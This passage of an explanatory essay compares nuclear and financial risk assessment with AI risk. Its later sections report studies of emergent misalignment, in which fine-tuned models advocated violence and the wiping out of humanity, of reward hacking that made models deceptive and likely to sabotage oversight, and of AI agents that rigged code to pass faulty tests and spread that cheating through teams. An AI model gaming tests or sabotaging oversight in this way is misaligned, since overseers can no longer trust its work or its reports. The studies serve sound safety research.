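At Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, boiling water could increase the reactor's power, as Michael Short explains in *Chernobyl*, a lecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The reactor was an RBMK, in which graphite blocks did most of the moderating, or slowing of neutrons, and water flowed past the fuel in separate tubes. The water absorbed some neutrons. When it boiled, it absorbed fewer, while the graphite kept slowing the rest, so power rose and boiled more water. Below about 20 per cent of full power, this positive feedback outweighed the negative feedback from the fuel.

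On the night of 25–26 April 1986, the operators were preparing a safety test to see whether the turbine could power the emergency equipment as it spun down after a loss of outside power. The grid controller made them wait at half power, and meanwhile xenon-135, a fission product that strongly absorbs neutrons, built up in the fuel. When they resumed, power sank to about 30 megawatts, roughly 1 per cent of normal. To raise it, they pulled out all but six or seven control rods, although the rules required at least 30 to stay in. They had also disabled the emergency cooling system.

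Each step made some sense as a response to the one before, but together they left the reactor in its least stable range with almost no rods in place. Power climbed as the xenon burned away and the water began to boil. At 1:23:40 the operators ordered all the rods in. The rods took seven to ten seconds to go in, and their graphite tips at first strengthened the reaction. Within about four seconds, power reached some 100 times its normal maximum. The CANDU course puts k about 2.5 percentage points beyond prompt critical, nearly four times the width of the controllable band. Steam blew off the reactor's 1,000-ton lid, a second explosion followed, and there was no containment building to hold in the radioactive material.

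Short blames both the design and the operators. International safety advisers at first put most of the blame on the operators, but their 1992 review gave the design much more weight, partly because nobody had properly warned the crew that inserting the rods could raise the power. The Chernobyl reactor was a fixed machine with a known kind of flaw, whose physics was understood, but its operators kept changing their plan during the night.

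### Barriers and leftover heat

Control rods can stop a chain reaction within seconds, but the fission products in the fuel go on decaying. Just after shutdown they produce about 6 or 7 per cent of the reactor's full heat output. This falls quickly, but the fuel can still melt if cooling fails in the following hours or days. Unlike a nuclear weapon whose weak link has melted, most reactors in service today are not safe if left unattended, because people or equipment must keep water moving through them.

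Reactor designers rely on defence in depth. The ceramic fuel pellets hold most of the radioactive material and sit inside sealed metal tubes called cladding. A thick steel vessel and its pipework contain the fuel and cooling water, and in most designs a reinforced building encloses everything. Control rods, emergency pumps, backup generators and trained staff protect these barriers.

The four barriers are not fully independent, because loss of cooling is a common-cause failure that threatens all of them. If cooling fails for long enough, the cladding overheats and reacts with steam, the pellets melt, and the molten fuel can damage the vessel. The reaction between the cladding and steam also produces hydrogen, which can explode and damage the building.

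### Counting the ways to an accident

In the 1960s, engineers mostly designed reactors for the worst accident they could reasonably imagine and assumed that a plant able to contain it could also handle anything smaller. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023), a review of Thomas Wellock's history of nuclear risk, describes how this approach stopped satisfying the public. US officials asked Norman Rasmussen, an engineering professor, to work out how likely a major accident was. No such accident had happened at a commercial plant, so his team couldn't estimate the likelihood from past accidents. They instead calculated the chances of the chains of failures that could lead to one, in a plant with some 20,000 safety components. Their Reactor Safety Study (1975) was the first full probabilistic risk assessment of nuclear power.

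*Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016), a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes how analysts usually build such an assessment, starting with an event tree. The NRC's *Event tree* defines this as a diagram that starts from a disturbance and branches on whether each safety system works, until every path ends in safe recovery or core damage.

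Here is a small event tree with invented numbers. A plant loses grid power once in 20 years on average. Its diesel generators fail to start one time in 100. When they do, a steam-driven pump has to cool the core until power returns, and it fails one time in 20.

| Diesel generators | Steam-driven pump | Outcome | Frequency per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Not needed | Safe | 0.05 × 0.99 = 0.0495 |
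| Fail | Works | Safe | 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.95 = 0.000475 |
| Fail | Fails | Core damage | 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.000025 |

This plant would suffer core damage from loss of grid power about once in 40,000 years. A real assessment adds up the frequencies of thousands or even millions of such sequences that start with burst pipes, fires, earthquakes and many other events.

Suppose the plant stands on a coast, and once in 1,000 years a flood both cuts the grid connection and disables the generators. This adds a path to core damage with a frequency of 0.001 × 1 × 0.05 = 0.00005 per year, twice that of the original path. An analyst who built the tree assuming that the generators fail independently of the grid would miss it.

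Something very like this happened at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in March 2011. Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, notes that the site had 13 backup generators. If each had one chance in ten of failing in a given year, and the failures were independent, twelve would fail together about once in 100 billion years. The tsunami disabled twelve at once. Engineers had known about common-cause failures for decades, and the 1975 study had drawn attention to them, but it is hard to find every shared cause and to know how often each will occur.

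Risk assessment has nevertheless improved reactors. The 1975 safety study found, against the prevailing view, that a small pipe break could contribute more to the risk than the large break engineers had designed for. Later assessments drew attention to the danger of a complete loss of electrical power. But analysts have often added accident sequences to the list after a surprise. In March 1975, workers using a candle to look for air leaks at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama accidentally set fire to the foam sealing around the control cables. The safety study analysed that fire only briefly, and detailed methods for assessing fires came later. Around 1990, a French study found that under some conditions a shut-down reactor could be about as likely to suffer core damage as one at full power, and US analysts then began to examine shutdowns too. Siu and colleagues accept that no practical method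 can guarantee a complete list.

### The estimates against the record

The Reactor Safety Study put the chance of a core melt at one in 20,000 per reactor per year. An official review criticised the study in 1978 and, according to the NRC, called for more use of operating data. The NRC then announced that it did not consider the study's estimates of overall risk reliable, though it kept and developed the method.

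Using the accident record to the end of 2011, Rose and Sweeting (2016), in *How safe is nuclear power?*, estimated a rate of one core melt per 3,704 reactor-years, a reactor-year being one reactor operating for one year. Their longer account, *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects* (2016), bases the calculation on four accidents in 14,766 reactor-years. With so few accidents the estimate is rough, and the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from one in 1,442 to one in 13,548. The 1975 estimate of one in 20,000 lies outside that interval. If it had been the true rate for all reactors, the chance of four or more independent melts would have been less than 1 per cent.

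Raju counts eight damaged cores in 15,247 reactor-years to the end of 2012, or one in about 1,900. Half of the gap between this count and Rose and Sweeting's comes from Fukushima, which Raju counts as three reactors and Rose and Sweeting count as one event. Counting reactors makes sense for estimating how often a core is damaged, but the three failures had one cause, so they were not independent evidence. Both lists include Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, and the rest of the gap comes from older and smaller accidents. Raju adds two partial melts in France and one in East Germany, while Rose and Sweeting include one in Britain in 1967.

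Siu and colleagues reply that these accidents can't simply be pooled, because dividing accidents by reactor-years treats all reactors, in all decades, as the same. An accident at an RBMK without a containment building then counts as evidence about an American plant that has one, and a melt in 1969 counts as evidence about a plant that engineers have since modified many times. Risk assessments of US plants in recent use give annual risks from about one in 250,000 to one in 10,000, with an average of around one in 20,000.

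Much of this is right, and the American record alone fits their estimates fairly well. US light-water reactors had one core-damage accident, Three Mile Island, in about 3,840 reactor-years. If the true rate were one in 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of at least one such accident in that time would be about one in six, so the accident is weak evidence against that rate. But the record would also fit a rate ten times worse. Rejecting the pooled figures leaves the NRC with very little accident data to check any plant's estimate against. It can check the failure rates of individual components, and the recorded rates for pumps, valves and generators mostly agree with the values in the assessments. It is much harder to test whether analysts have found all the important combinations of failures.

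The estimates for new designs are even harder to check. Westinghouse claimed about one core-damage accident in two million reactor-years for its AP1000. Raju calculates that the historical record makes such claims virtually impossible, even if reactors have been improving steadily. But he assumes that they have improved by at most a factor of 50 since the early commercial plants, and the Westinghouse figure is about 1,000 times lower than the historical rate, so much of his conclusion follows from that assumption. His result is good evidence against very low accident rates for the reactors that were running up to 2012. It can't show how safe a substantially different design is, and such designs haven't operated for long enough to show it either.

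No power reactor has had a core melt since Fukushima. With more than 400 reactors operating, the world's total experience should now be around 21,000 reactor-years. That would lower Rose and Sweeting's rate to about one in 5,000 reactor-years and Raju's to about one in 2,600. The interval around Rose and Sweeting's rate would extend to roughly one in 19,000, so the 1975 estimate still looks optimistic for the world as a whole, but no longer absurd.

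### Three Mile Island and normal accidents

The accident on which Perrow built his theory began at about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped. The reactor shut down within seconds, as designed. Backup pumps started, but maintenance workers had left valves on their pipes closed. A relief valve opened to release pressure and then stuck open, letting cooling water escape.

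A lamp in the control room went out when the control system signaled the relief valve to close, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed. They had no direct reading of the water level in the core. They inferred from a related gauge that there was too much water in the system, which their training had taught them to avoid, so they cut back the emergency cooling. About half the core melted. The containment building held, and little radioactivity escaped.

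In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Perrow argued that blaming the operators did not explain the accident at Three Mile Island. A stuck valve, a misleading lamp and a maintenance error were each ordinary faults, but together they produced a situation that nobody in the control room could have understood in time. He called such accidents normal because he considered nuclear plants among the most interactively complex and tightly coupled systems.

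Perrow also thought that no organisation could manage such a system well. Operators who face unexpected interactions need the freedom to investigate and improvise, which calls for decentralised authority. Tight coupling leaves no time for that, so they also need drilled responses and central control. He argued that a plant can't have both, and that the country should abandon nuclear power.

On 9 June 1985, the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which had nearly the same design as Three Mile Island, lost its main supply of feedwater. Twelve pieces of equipment malfunctioned within about twenty minutes, and some of the failures had common causes. A relief valve stuck open, as one had at Three Mile Island in 1979. Two operators ran down to the basement, despite a rule against running, unlocked the pump rooms and restarted the backup pumps by hand, and the core survived.

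Rose and Sweeting believe that their accident rate supports Perrow. It does support his view that reactors would keep having serious accidents, but it provides little evidence for his explanation of them. Chernobyl was largely due to a bad design and Fukushima to a flood the plant was not ready for, and neither required an obscure interaction among working parts. Perrow's theory also does not specify a rate, so it is hard to see what record would count against it. One core melt in 5,000 reactor-years and one in five million would both be compatible with accidents being inevitable in the long run.

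### High-reliability organisations

In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and others at the University of California, Berkeley, took the opposite starting point. They looked for organisations that ran dangerous, complicated operations with very few serious accidents. To learn how these organisations did it, they spent time on US Navy aircraft carriers, in air traffic control centres and at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California.

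Their main finding was a direct answer to Perrow's dilemma. On a carrier, the formal chain of command governs routine work, but when the pace rises, authority moves to whoever knows most about the immediate problem. Even a junior sailor can halt a landing by signalling that the deck is unsafe. Constant training gives people shared habits, so they can act independently without working against each other. The researchers also found that staff looked for small errors and reported their own, and that managers spent money on backup and training that a purely commercial firm might have cut.

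The evidence for this is weaker than it may appear, because the researchers chose organisations that had already done well. Luck and good management are especially hard to tell apart at nuclear plants. A plant with a yearly meltdown risk of one in 3,700 has a 99 per cent chance of running for 40 years without one, so a clean record is almost no evidence of good management. Air traffic control is also a poor test of Perrow's theory, because its designers deliberately loosened the coupling between aircraft.

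There is more data on minor events, but it doesn't settle the matter. Wellock's reviewer reports that the rate of nuclear "events" fell by more than a factor of four after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. In one of the two lists Rose and Sweeting used, incidents and accidents fell from about 0.01 per reactor-year in 1963 to 0.004 in 2010. In the other, the rate was roughly constant after the first 500 reactor-years. Both lists depend on what journalists and researchers happened to learn about, because the IAEA does not publish a full record.

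Organisations can also fail to act on what they know. The company that ran Fukushima had considered higher sea walls and rejected them, in part because managers feared that visible safety work would suggest the plant was unsafe.

### In what sense a reactor is static

Perrow's argument applies even to reactors that do not adapt. Three Mile Island and the English chemical reactor that Leveson describes both surprised their operators, although neither design had changed.

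The Berkeley research is about the staff, who do adapt. They can make a reactor more dangerous, as at Chernobyl, or rescue it, as at Davis-Besse. The NRC's case against pooling old accidents also depends on plants changing over time, but those changes are mostly deliberate modifications to equipment and procedures, which the regulator can review. The hardware is therefore still static in the sense used here.

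A reactor clearly differs from an adaptive system in how it responds to a repair. After 1986, engineers changed the fuel and control rods in the remaining RBMKs, which greatly weakened the feedback that had destroyed the reactor at Chernobyl. Managers may still neglect a repair, and a later modification may undo it, but the reactor's physics does not change in response to attempts to control it.

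## Emergent behaviour and the attempt to list failures in advance

An event tree for a reactor contains only the accidents that somebody thought to draw. This matters because of how engineers define risk. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, use a definition that Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick proposed in 1981, in which a risk consists of a scenario, its likelihood and its consequences. If each consequence has a number, such as deaths or dollars, the total risk is a sum over the scenarios on the list:

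risk = p₁c₁ + p₂c₂ + … + pₙcₙ,

where p is a scenario's likelihood and c its consequence. Analysts can add a margin for scenarios missing from the list, but the sum doesn't tell them how large the margin should be.

The list of possible failures is long because components can interact. A plant with 20,000 safety components has about 200 million pairs of components and more than a trillion sets of three. Reactor analysts cope because most components cannot affect one another. A pump can affect a valve only through a pipe, a cable, a shared room or an operator, and the plant's drawings show most of these connections. The fire at Browns Ferry was a surprise partly because it spread through a connection that analysts had not taken seriously.

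No drawing shows which parts can affect which in a system whose parts respond to one another's behaviour. In a market, any order can influence any other trader through the price, and an AI program that reads a shared file may react to anything in it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) concludes that classical risk assessment works where engineers can specify and bound the failures, but that general-purpose AI does not meet this condition. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) says that an AI system can itself produce new kinds of failure, for instance by meeting its objective in a way its designers did not anticipate.

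### The flash crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. The Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points, or about 9 per cent, and CNNMoney (2010) put the temporary loss at $1 trillion. Traders were already nervous about European government debt, but no news that afternoon could explain a fall of that size and speed.

Staff of the two US market regulators published a joint explanation on 30 September. They traced the crash to an investment firm that sold 75,000 "E-mini" contracts, whose value follows the S&P 500 share index, to protect its shareholdings against further losses. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the firm used a program to sell them at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

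High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within seconds, were among the first buyers. They did not want to hold the contracts for long, so they sold them, often to one another. Arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets, bought the cheap E-minis and sold the corresponding shares, which spread the fall to the stock market. Many firms that normally stand ready to trade individual shares then pulled back. With so few serious offers left, some shares changed hands for less than a penny and others for $100,000.

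The selling program in effect treated volume as a sign that buyers were available. This is reasonable on an ordinary day, but volume also rises when traders pass the same contracts back and forth. Suppose that other business accounts for B contracts a minute, and that each contract the program sells changes hands m times before someone keeps it. The volume V in minute t is then

Vₜ = B + 0.09 × m × Vₜ₋₁.

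The product 0.09 × m works like the multiplication factor in a reactor. Volume settles about 10 per cent above B if m is 1, and at about 3.6 times B if m is 8. If m is 12, the product exceeds 1 and volume grows by at least 8 per cent every minute, so the program sells faster and faster until its order runs out. The model is simplified, but the real m was certainly high at the worst moment. In one stretch of about 15 seconds, high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts but ended with only about 200 more than they started with, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Unlike a reactor's multiplication factor, which a physicist can measure in advance, m depends on how other people's programs respond and can change within seconds.

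None of this required a malfunction. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined individual transactions and found that the most active high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern as prices fell. Fixed rules can therefore produce emergent behaviour when enough of them interact, and testing each program alone would probably have found no fault.

CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange where E-minis trade, disputed the emphasis on one seller, pointing out that the order made up only 1.3 per cent of the day's E-mini volume and less than 9 per cent of the volume while the program was selling. The 1.3 per cent figure supports the view that there was no single culprit, which Chilton (2010), then a commissioner at one of the regulators, expressed in *Crash Cart*. The 9 per cent figure shows very little, because the program was designed to stay at 9 per cent of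 volume and would have done so even if most of the remaining volume had been traders passing the same contracts back and forth.

The E-mini's fall ended after a circuit breaker, a rule that halts trading when prices move too far or too fast. US stock exchanges had adopted market-wide circuit breakers after the crash of October 1987, but the fall on 6 May was too small to trigger them. By 2:45:28 p.m., standing orders to buy the E-mini had shrunk to less than 1 per cent of their level at the start of the day, and its exchange's own automatic circuit breaker stopped trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied and began to recover. From June 2010, regulators also required exchanges to pause trading for five minutes in any S&P 500 share whose price moved by 10 per cent within five minutes.

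One recovery after one pause does not prove that the pause caused it. But a circuit breaker has a clear advantage over a list of failures, because it responds to a falling price whatever the reason for the fall. It works in a market because the price is easy to measure and a short halt does little harm. An AI system would need a comparable signal of trouble and a state in which it could safely stop.

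### Emergent misalignment

A single AI model can also fail in ways that few people would have listed in advance. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, OpenAI's language model, by training it further on 6,000 requests for computer code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. Anyone listing the likely consequences would have included that the model might write insecure code.

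It did, but it also gave harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that it told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and advocated wiping out humanity. Betley and colleagues called this "emergent misalignment". Giordani (2025) notes in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and one open model. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes the two main controls. Models trained on secure code did not show the effect, and neither did models trained on insecure code that the examples presented as teaching material. The flaws in the code were therefore not enough to cause the effect, and the context in which the model learned them also mattered.

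Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI soon found the same effect outside code. For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), they generated questions in eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct and incorrect answers. Models fine-tuned on incorrect answers became misaligned well outside the field they were trained on, while models fine-tuned on correct answers did not. When they asked a model trained on bad car-maintenance advice for ten ways to make money quickly, its first three ideas were to rob a bank, start a Ponzi scheme and counterfeit money. In health, a training set with 25 per cent subtly incorrect answers was enough to cause some misalignment, while in code it took 75 per cent.

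Wang and colleagues attribute the effect to personas, the characters a language model learns to imitate from its training text. On their account, training a model to give bad answers strengthens the villainous characters who would give them, and the model takes on those characters' other behaviour as well. They used a sparse autoencoder, which separates a network's internal activity into many features, some of which people can interpret. One feature, which responds to quotations from morally questionable characters, became more active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it in the fine-tuned models reduced their misalignment. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models and traced them to web pages about villains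 and domination. Steering single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62 per cent.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the idea of a general evil persona. They chose 822 questions that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far the model's internal activity on each question was from its activity on the training examples. The smaller the distance, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. Models they had simply told to be evil showed no such consistent pattern.

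The two accounts may be partly compatible, since a persona could be stronger in some contexts than in others. A risk assessor will care more about how much the distance measure could have predicted. It ranks questions by how badly a harmful dataset will affect the answers, which is useful once somebody suspects the dataset. But Betley and colleagues could not have learned from distance alone that insecure code was a cause for concern.

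Fine-tuning a model on deliberately bad answers is also artificial. A more realistic case is reward hacking, in which a model scores well on the measure used in training or testing without doing what the measure was meant to capture. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in 2025 that models which learned to cheat in its own training environments became misaligned on unrelated tasks. Golechha, Black and Bloom followed up this result at the UK AI Security Institute in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. Wang and colleagues had found a narrower effect. Their models that learned to cheat on coding problems became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but scored zero on the main test of misalignment.

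### Cheating in teams of agents

Emergent misalignment appears after training has changed a model's weights. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) shows that models with fixed weights can also behave very differently in a group. It reports 17 experiments, with designs and analyses registered in advance, on AI agents, which are models that can take actions such as running code. The experiments involved 20,111 agents, but each was a single working session of a model, and about 80 per cent used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

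Each agent received a programming problem and a set of tests, one of which expected a wrong answer, so correct code would always fail it. Agents were instructed not to bypass the tests or write code aimed at particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent that cheated broke these rules to make the faulty test pass, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer whenever that test ran.

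Seven per cent of the agents that worked alone cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16, with a shared file showing the code that teammates had submitted in the previous round. An automatic check had labelled each submission accepted or rejected, based only on whether it passed the visible tests. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

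An assessor who knew only the result for single agents, and treated the agents as independent, would put the chance that four agents all cheat on the same problem at 0.07⁴, or about one in 42,000. Now suppose the check accepts the first agent's code when it cheats, and the other three see this before they start. The chance that all four cheat becomes roughly 0.07 × 0.94³, or one in 17.

In the first round, when the shared file was still empty and the teams had no bad example to copy, 33 per cent of agents cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions explaining that the check accepts code that passes the visible tests. Agents working alone with that sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents without it cheated in 4 of 68. An analyst would be unlikely to list such a harmless-looking sentence as a hazard.

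Catching the cheats did not reliably prevent more cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Even so, 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the file also cheated, nearly always after seeing it marked as rejected. One likely reason is that the file supplied a working method as well as a sign of approval. Every honest solution failed the faulty test, and the cheat showed how to pass it.

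Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the unlabelled work of six neighbours. He planted one agent that always cheated. The share of cheaters rose from 11 per cent in the first round after the cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for other agents. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, cheating after three rounds was 12 per cent instead of 30. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so the habit did not always last.

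The results also depend heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and when it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. But another 2026 study, which Vaid cites, found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so these results don't mean that one company has solved the problem. All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The experiments are strong evidence that seeing a cheat can cause cheating, but not of how often this happens in ordinary use. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a case in which undesired behaviour seems to have spread through a swarm of agents via a message board. The strength of that effect is unclear, because the agents probably found the board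 only when they were already looking for ways to cheat.

### Whether emergence is an artefact

Researchers have argued before about whether surprising behaviour in AI is really emergent. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities" in language models. On some tasks, such as some kinds of arithmetic, small models scored close to zero and larger ones suddenly did well. This was a safety concern because dangerous abilities might also appear without warning. In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied that many of the sudden jumps came from how researchers had scored the tasks.

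In a simple version of their argument, an answer has ten symbols and a model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. If the score counts only perfect answers, the model's expected score is p¹⁰.

| Chance of getting each symbol right | Chance of a perfect answer |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 |
| 0.7 | 0.03 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 |
| 0.98 | 0.82 |

The model improves steadily, but its score stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply. A score that gave credit for each correct symbol would show the steady improvement.

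This is a good reason to distrust a sudden jump on a graph, but it is only partly reassuring. Many harms are all-or-nothing. For example, a program for breaking into a computer either works or doesn't. The smooth measure also gives a warning only if somebody has chosen it beforehand and knows what level is dangerous.

Later work on emergent misalignment gives the sceptics some support. Wang and colleagues trained models on mixtures of good and bad answers. The villain feature became noticeably more active when only 5 per cent of the answers were bad, while the behavioural test still gave a misalignment score of zero. The onset of misalignment therefore looked more sudden than it was, and the model's internal activity gave earlier warning. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could predict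 how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards.

Better measurement has also shown that the usual test, like any short list of failures, misses some. Many studies still use Betley's original eight questions. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 datasets and used 3,202 test items to check for eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and discrimination. The models trained on insecure code scored zero on average on the original eight questions, although discrimination had clearly increased. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on those questions, 68 per cent differed substantially in at least one kind of misbehaviour.

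The same study found large differences between models. On a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (the worst possible), the average shift was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, and shifts had no clear relation to model size. Part of the highest figure may reflect a loss of competence, and the lowest may only mean that the fine-tuning method barely reached parts of an unusual network. The researchers also trained each combination only once. Emergent misalignment is real, but nobody can yet say reliably which models are prone to it.

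It is also unclear how easily developers can reverse this misalignment. After insecure code had misaligned a model, Wang and colleagues nearly eliminated the misalignment by training the model on about 120 examples of secure code. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a model on risky financial advice and then on safe advice. At first, forty safe examples seemed to correct the model and keep it from becoming misaligned again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and once the researchers made the lengths similar, bad advice could misalign the model again. They studied only one base model, so their finding is a reason for caution about quick fixes but does not refute the earlier result.

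Interpretability research, which studies what goes on inside a model, may make more of these surprises predictable. So far it has worked best on faults that researchers already knew about. Wang and colleagues had seen the misbehaviour before they looked for its cause, and they leave open whether their method would find a kind that nobody had foreseen. Li and colleagues show that a tool that works for one fault can make another worse. They extracted a "misalignment direction", a pattern of internal activity associated with bad behaviour, from a model trained on insecure code. Removing that pattern from a model trained on bad medical advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5 to 15.3 per cent. Removing the medical model's own pattern lowered the rate to 1.3 per cent.

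Neither objection applies so easily to groups. The fall in the Dow was not an artefact of scoring, and regulators with detailed trading records still needed nearly five months to explain it. Nobody had seen all the trading programs together, although somebody had understood each one well enough to write it. Similarly, a complete understanding of one AI model would help predict how it reacts to a teammate's cheating only if somebody thought to ask about that situation.

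### Looking for unsafe commands

Nancy Leveson's response to this problem is to stop starting from broken parts. She regards an accident as a failure of control: someone or something gave a dangerous command, or failed to give a necessary one, and the system around it allowed this to happen. Her method, called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), has four steps:

1. Name the losses to avoid and the conditions that could lead to them.
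2. Draw the control loops, showing who or what gives commands, what the commands act on, and what information comes back.
3. For each command, ask when it would be dangerous to give it, to withhold it, to give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or to stop it too early or too late.
4. Ask how the controller could come to make that mistake, for example because it has a wrong or outdated picture of what is happening.

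In the flash crash, the selling program was a controller and its command was "sell 9 per cent of the last minute's volume", which is dangerous when few buyers are left. The program could keep giving that command because it used only volume, which was a poor guide to the number of buyers. The remedy is to make the program slow down or stop when the price drops sharply or buy orders run low. An analyst could find this remedy without foreseeing that high-frequency traders would pass contracts back and forth.

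The method also works quite well on Vaid's teams. Their controller is the automatic check, and its command is the label "accepted". The label is dangerous when the code breaks the rules, and the check can't detect this because it relies on tests the agents can see. Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests, which is also the fix this analysis suggests. However, the analysis would probably have missed the cheats that spread after rejection, because "rejected" was the correct label and looks like a safe command.

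These examples were analysed in hindsight, and STPA still depends on people asking the right questions. It helps most when the controllers and their commands are visible, as in a chemical plant or a team of agents with a shared file. It helps much less inside a neural network, where nobody has laid out the control loops. An analyst could treat "fine-tune the model on this dataset" as a command and ask when it would be dangerous, but before 2025 few people would have answered "when the dataset contains insecure code". The method also gives no probabilities, so an analyst cannot use it to decide which of a hundred dangerous commands to address first.

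### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI

Other researchers have tried to keep the probabilities. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that an analyst can break a power grid down into generators, lines and breakers with known failure rates, but cannot do this with a neural network. Their version of probabilistic risk assessment instead starts from four aspects of an AI system:

- its capabilities;
- its knowledge of particular fields;
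- its affordances, meaning what its surroundings allow it to do;
- the areas of life in which it could cause harm.

Assessors trace chains of cause and effect forward from the system and backward from the harm. They assign likelihood and severity to broad bands, such as powers of ten, and record the assumptions behind each choice. Going through the system's aspects one by one makes them look beyond the widely discussed dangers, though it can't guarantee a complete list.

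This example is invented but borrows two numbers from Vaid's experiments. A company uses AI agents to maintain hospital software that calculates drug doses. The relevant capability is writing code that passes a test without solving the problem. The relevant affordance is being able to submit code to an AI reviewer, which decides what goes forward. Working backward from a patient who receives the wrong dose, the assessor finds two more barriers: employees who check the software before release, and nurses or pharmacists who might notice a strange dose.

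| Step | Estimate | Source of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Agents meet a faulty test | 10 times a year | Invented here, but the company could count |
| An agent cheats to pass it | 30 in 68 | Measured by Vaid |
| The AI reviewer approves the cheat | 1 in 172 | Measured by Vaid |
| Employees release the code without noticing | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | Expert judgement |
| The error seriously harms a patient | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | Expert judgement |

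Multiplying the first three rows (10 × 0.44 × 0.0058) gives about 0.026 approved cheats a year. With the judgements included, the software would seriously harm a patient between once in 390,000 years and once in 3,900 years. All of that hundredfold range comes from the last two rows.

The two measured numbers are less certain than they look. Both come from one model working on programming puzzles, and a model like Claude Opus 5.5 might have a cheating rate close to zero. One approval in 172 is also consistent with a true approval rate of about 3 per cent, which would make the final risk five times higher.

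The table also omits the possibility that agents cheat after seeing a cheat. In Vaid's experiment, about a third of agents did so after seeing a cheat that the reviewer had nearly always rejected. If that happened here, it would add about 1.5 cheats a year, and if the reviewer approved those at the same rate, the total risk would rise by about a third. An assessor working before November 2026 would have had little reason to include this possibility.

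The multiplication also assumes that the reviewer judges every cheat independently. A reviewer that approves a cheat because of a blind spot will probably approve copies of it too. Jackson and colleagues discuss representing such connections with Bayesian networks, diagrams in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it. These networks require even more numbers than the table does, and experts find it hard to supply reliable ones.

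Published risk estimates for real AI systems often stop much earlier in the chain. Touzet and colleagues observe that developers mostly report what their models can do, which is only an input to a risk estimate. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers to model risks with "state of the art" methods, but according to Jackson and colleagues it doesn't define them, and there is no consensus on what they are. Their paper draws on a workshop with 22 experts and lists open questions about how to combine different kinds of evidence, how to get good judgements from experts and how to check a finished model. AI assessors don't yet have anything like the decades of records that reactor analysts can compare with their figures for pumps and valves, and a measured rate may become outdated when the next model comes out.

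The exercise can still show what to measure next. The company in the example would learn little from another thousand trials with agents and much more from planting errors in its own code and counting how many its employees catch.

The hospital could also add a safeguard that does not depend on the estimates. Touzet and colleagues compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that all five combine probabilities with firm guarantees against the worst events. The hospital's safeguard could be a simple device, separate from the AI-written software, that blocks any dose above a maximum. It would prevent overdoses from errors that nobody had listed, provided somebody can specify the maximum for each drug and patient.

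## Stating what safe behaviour is

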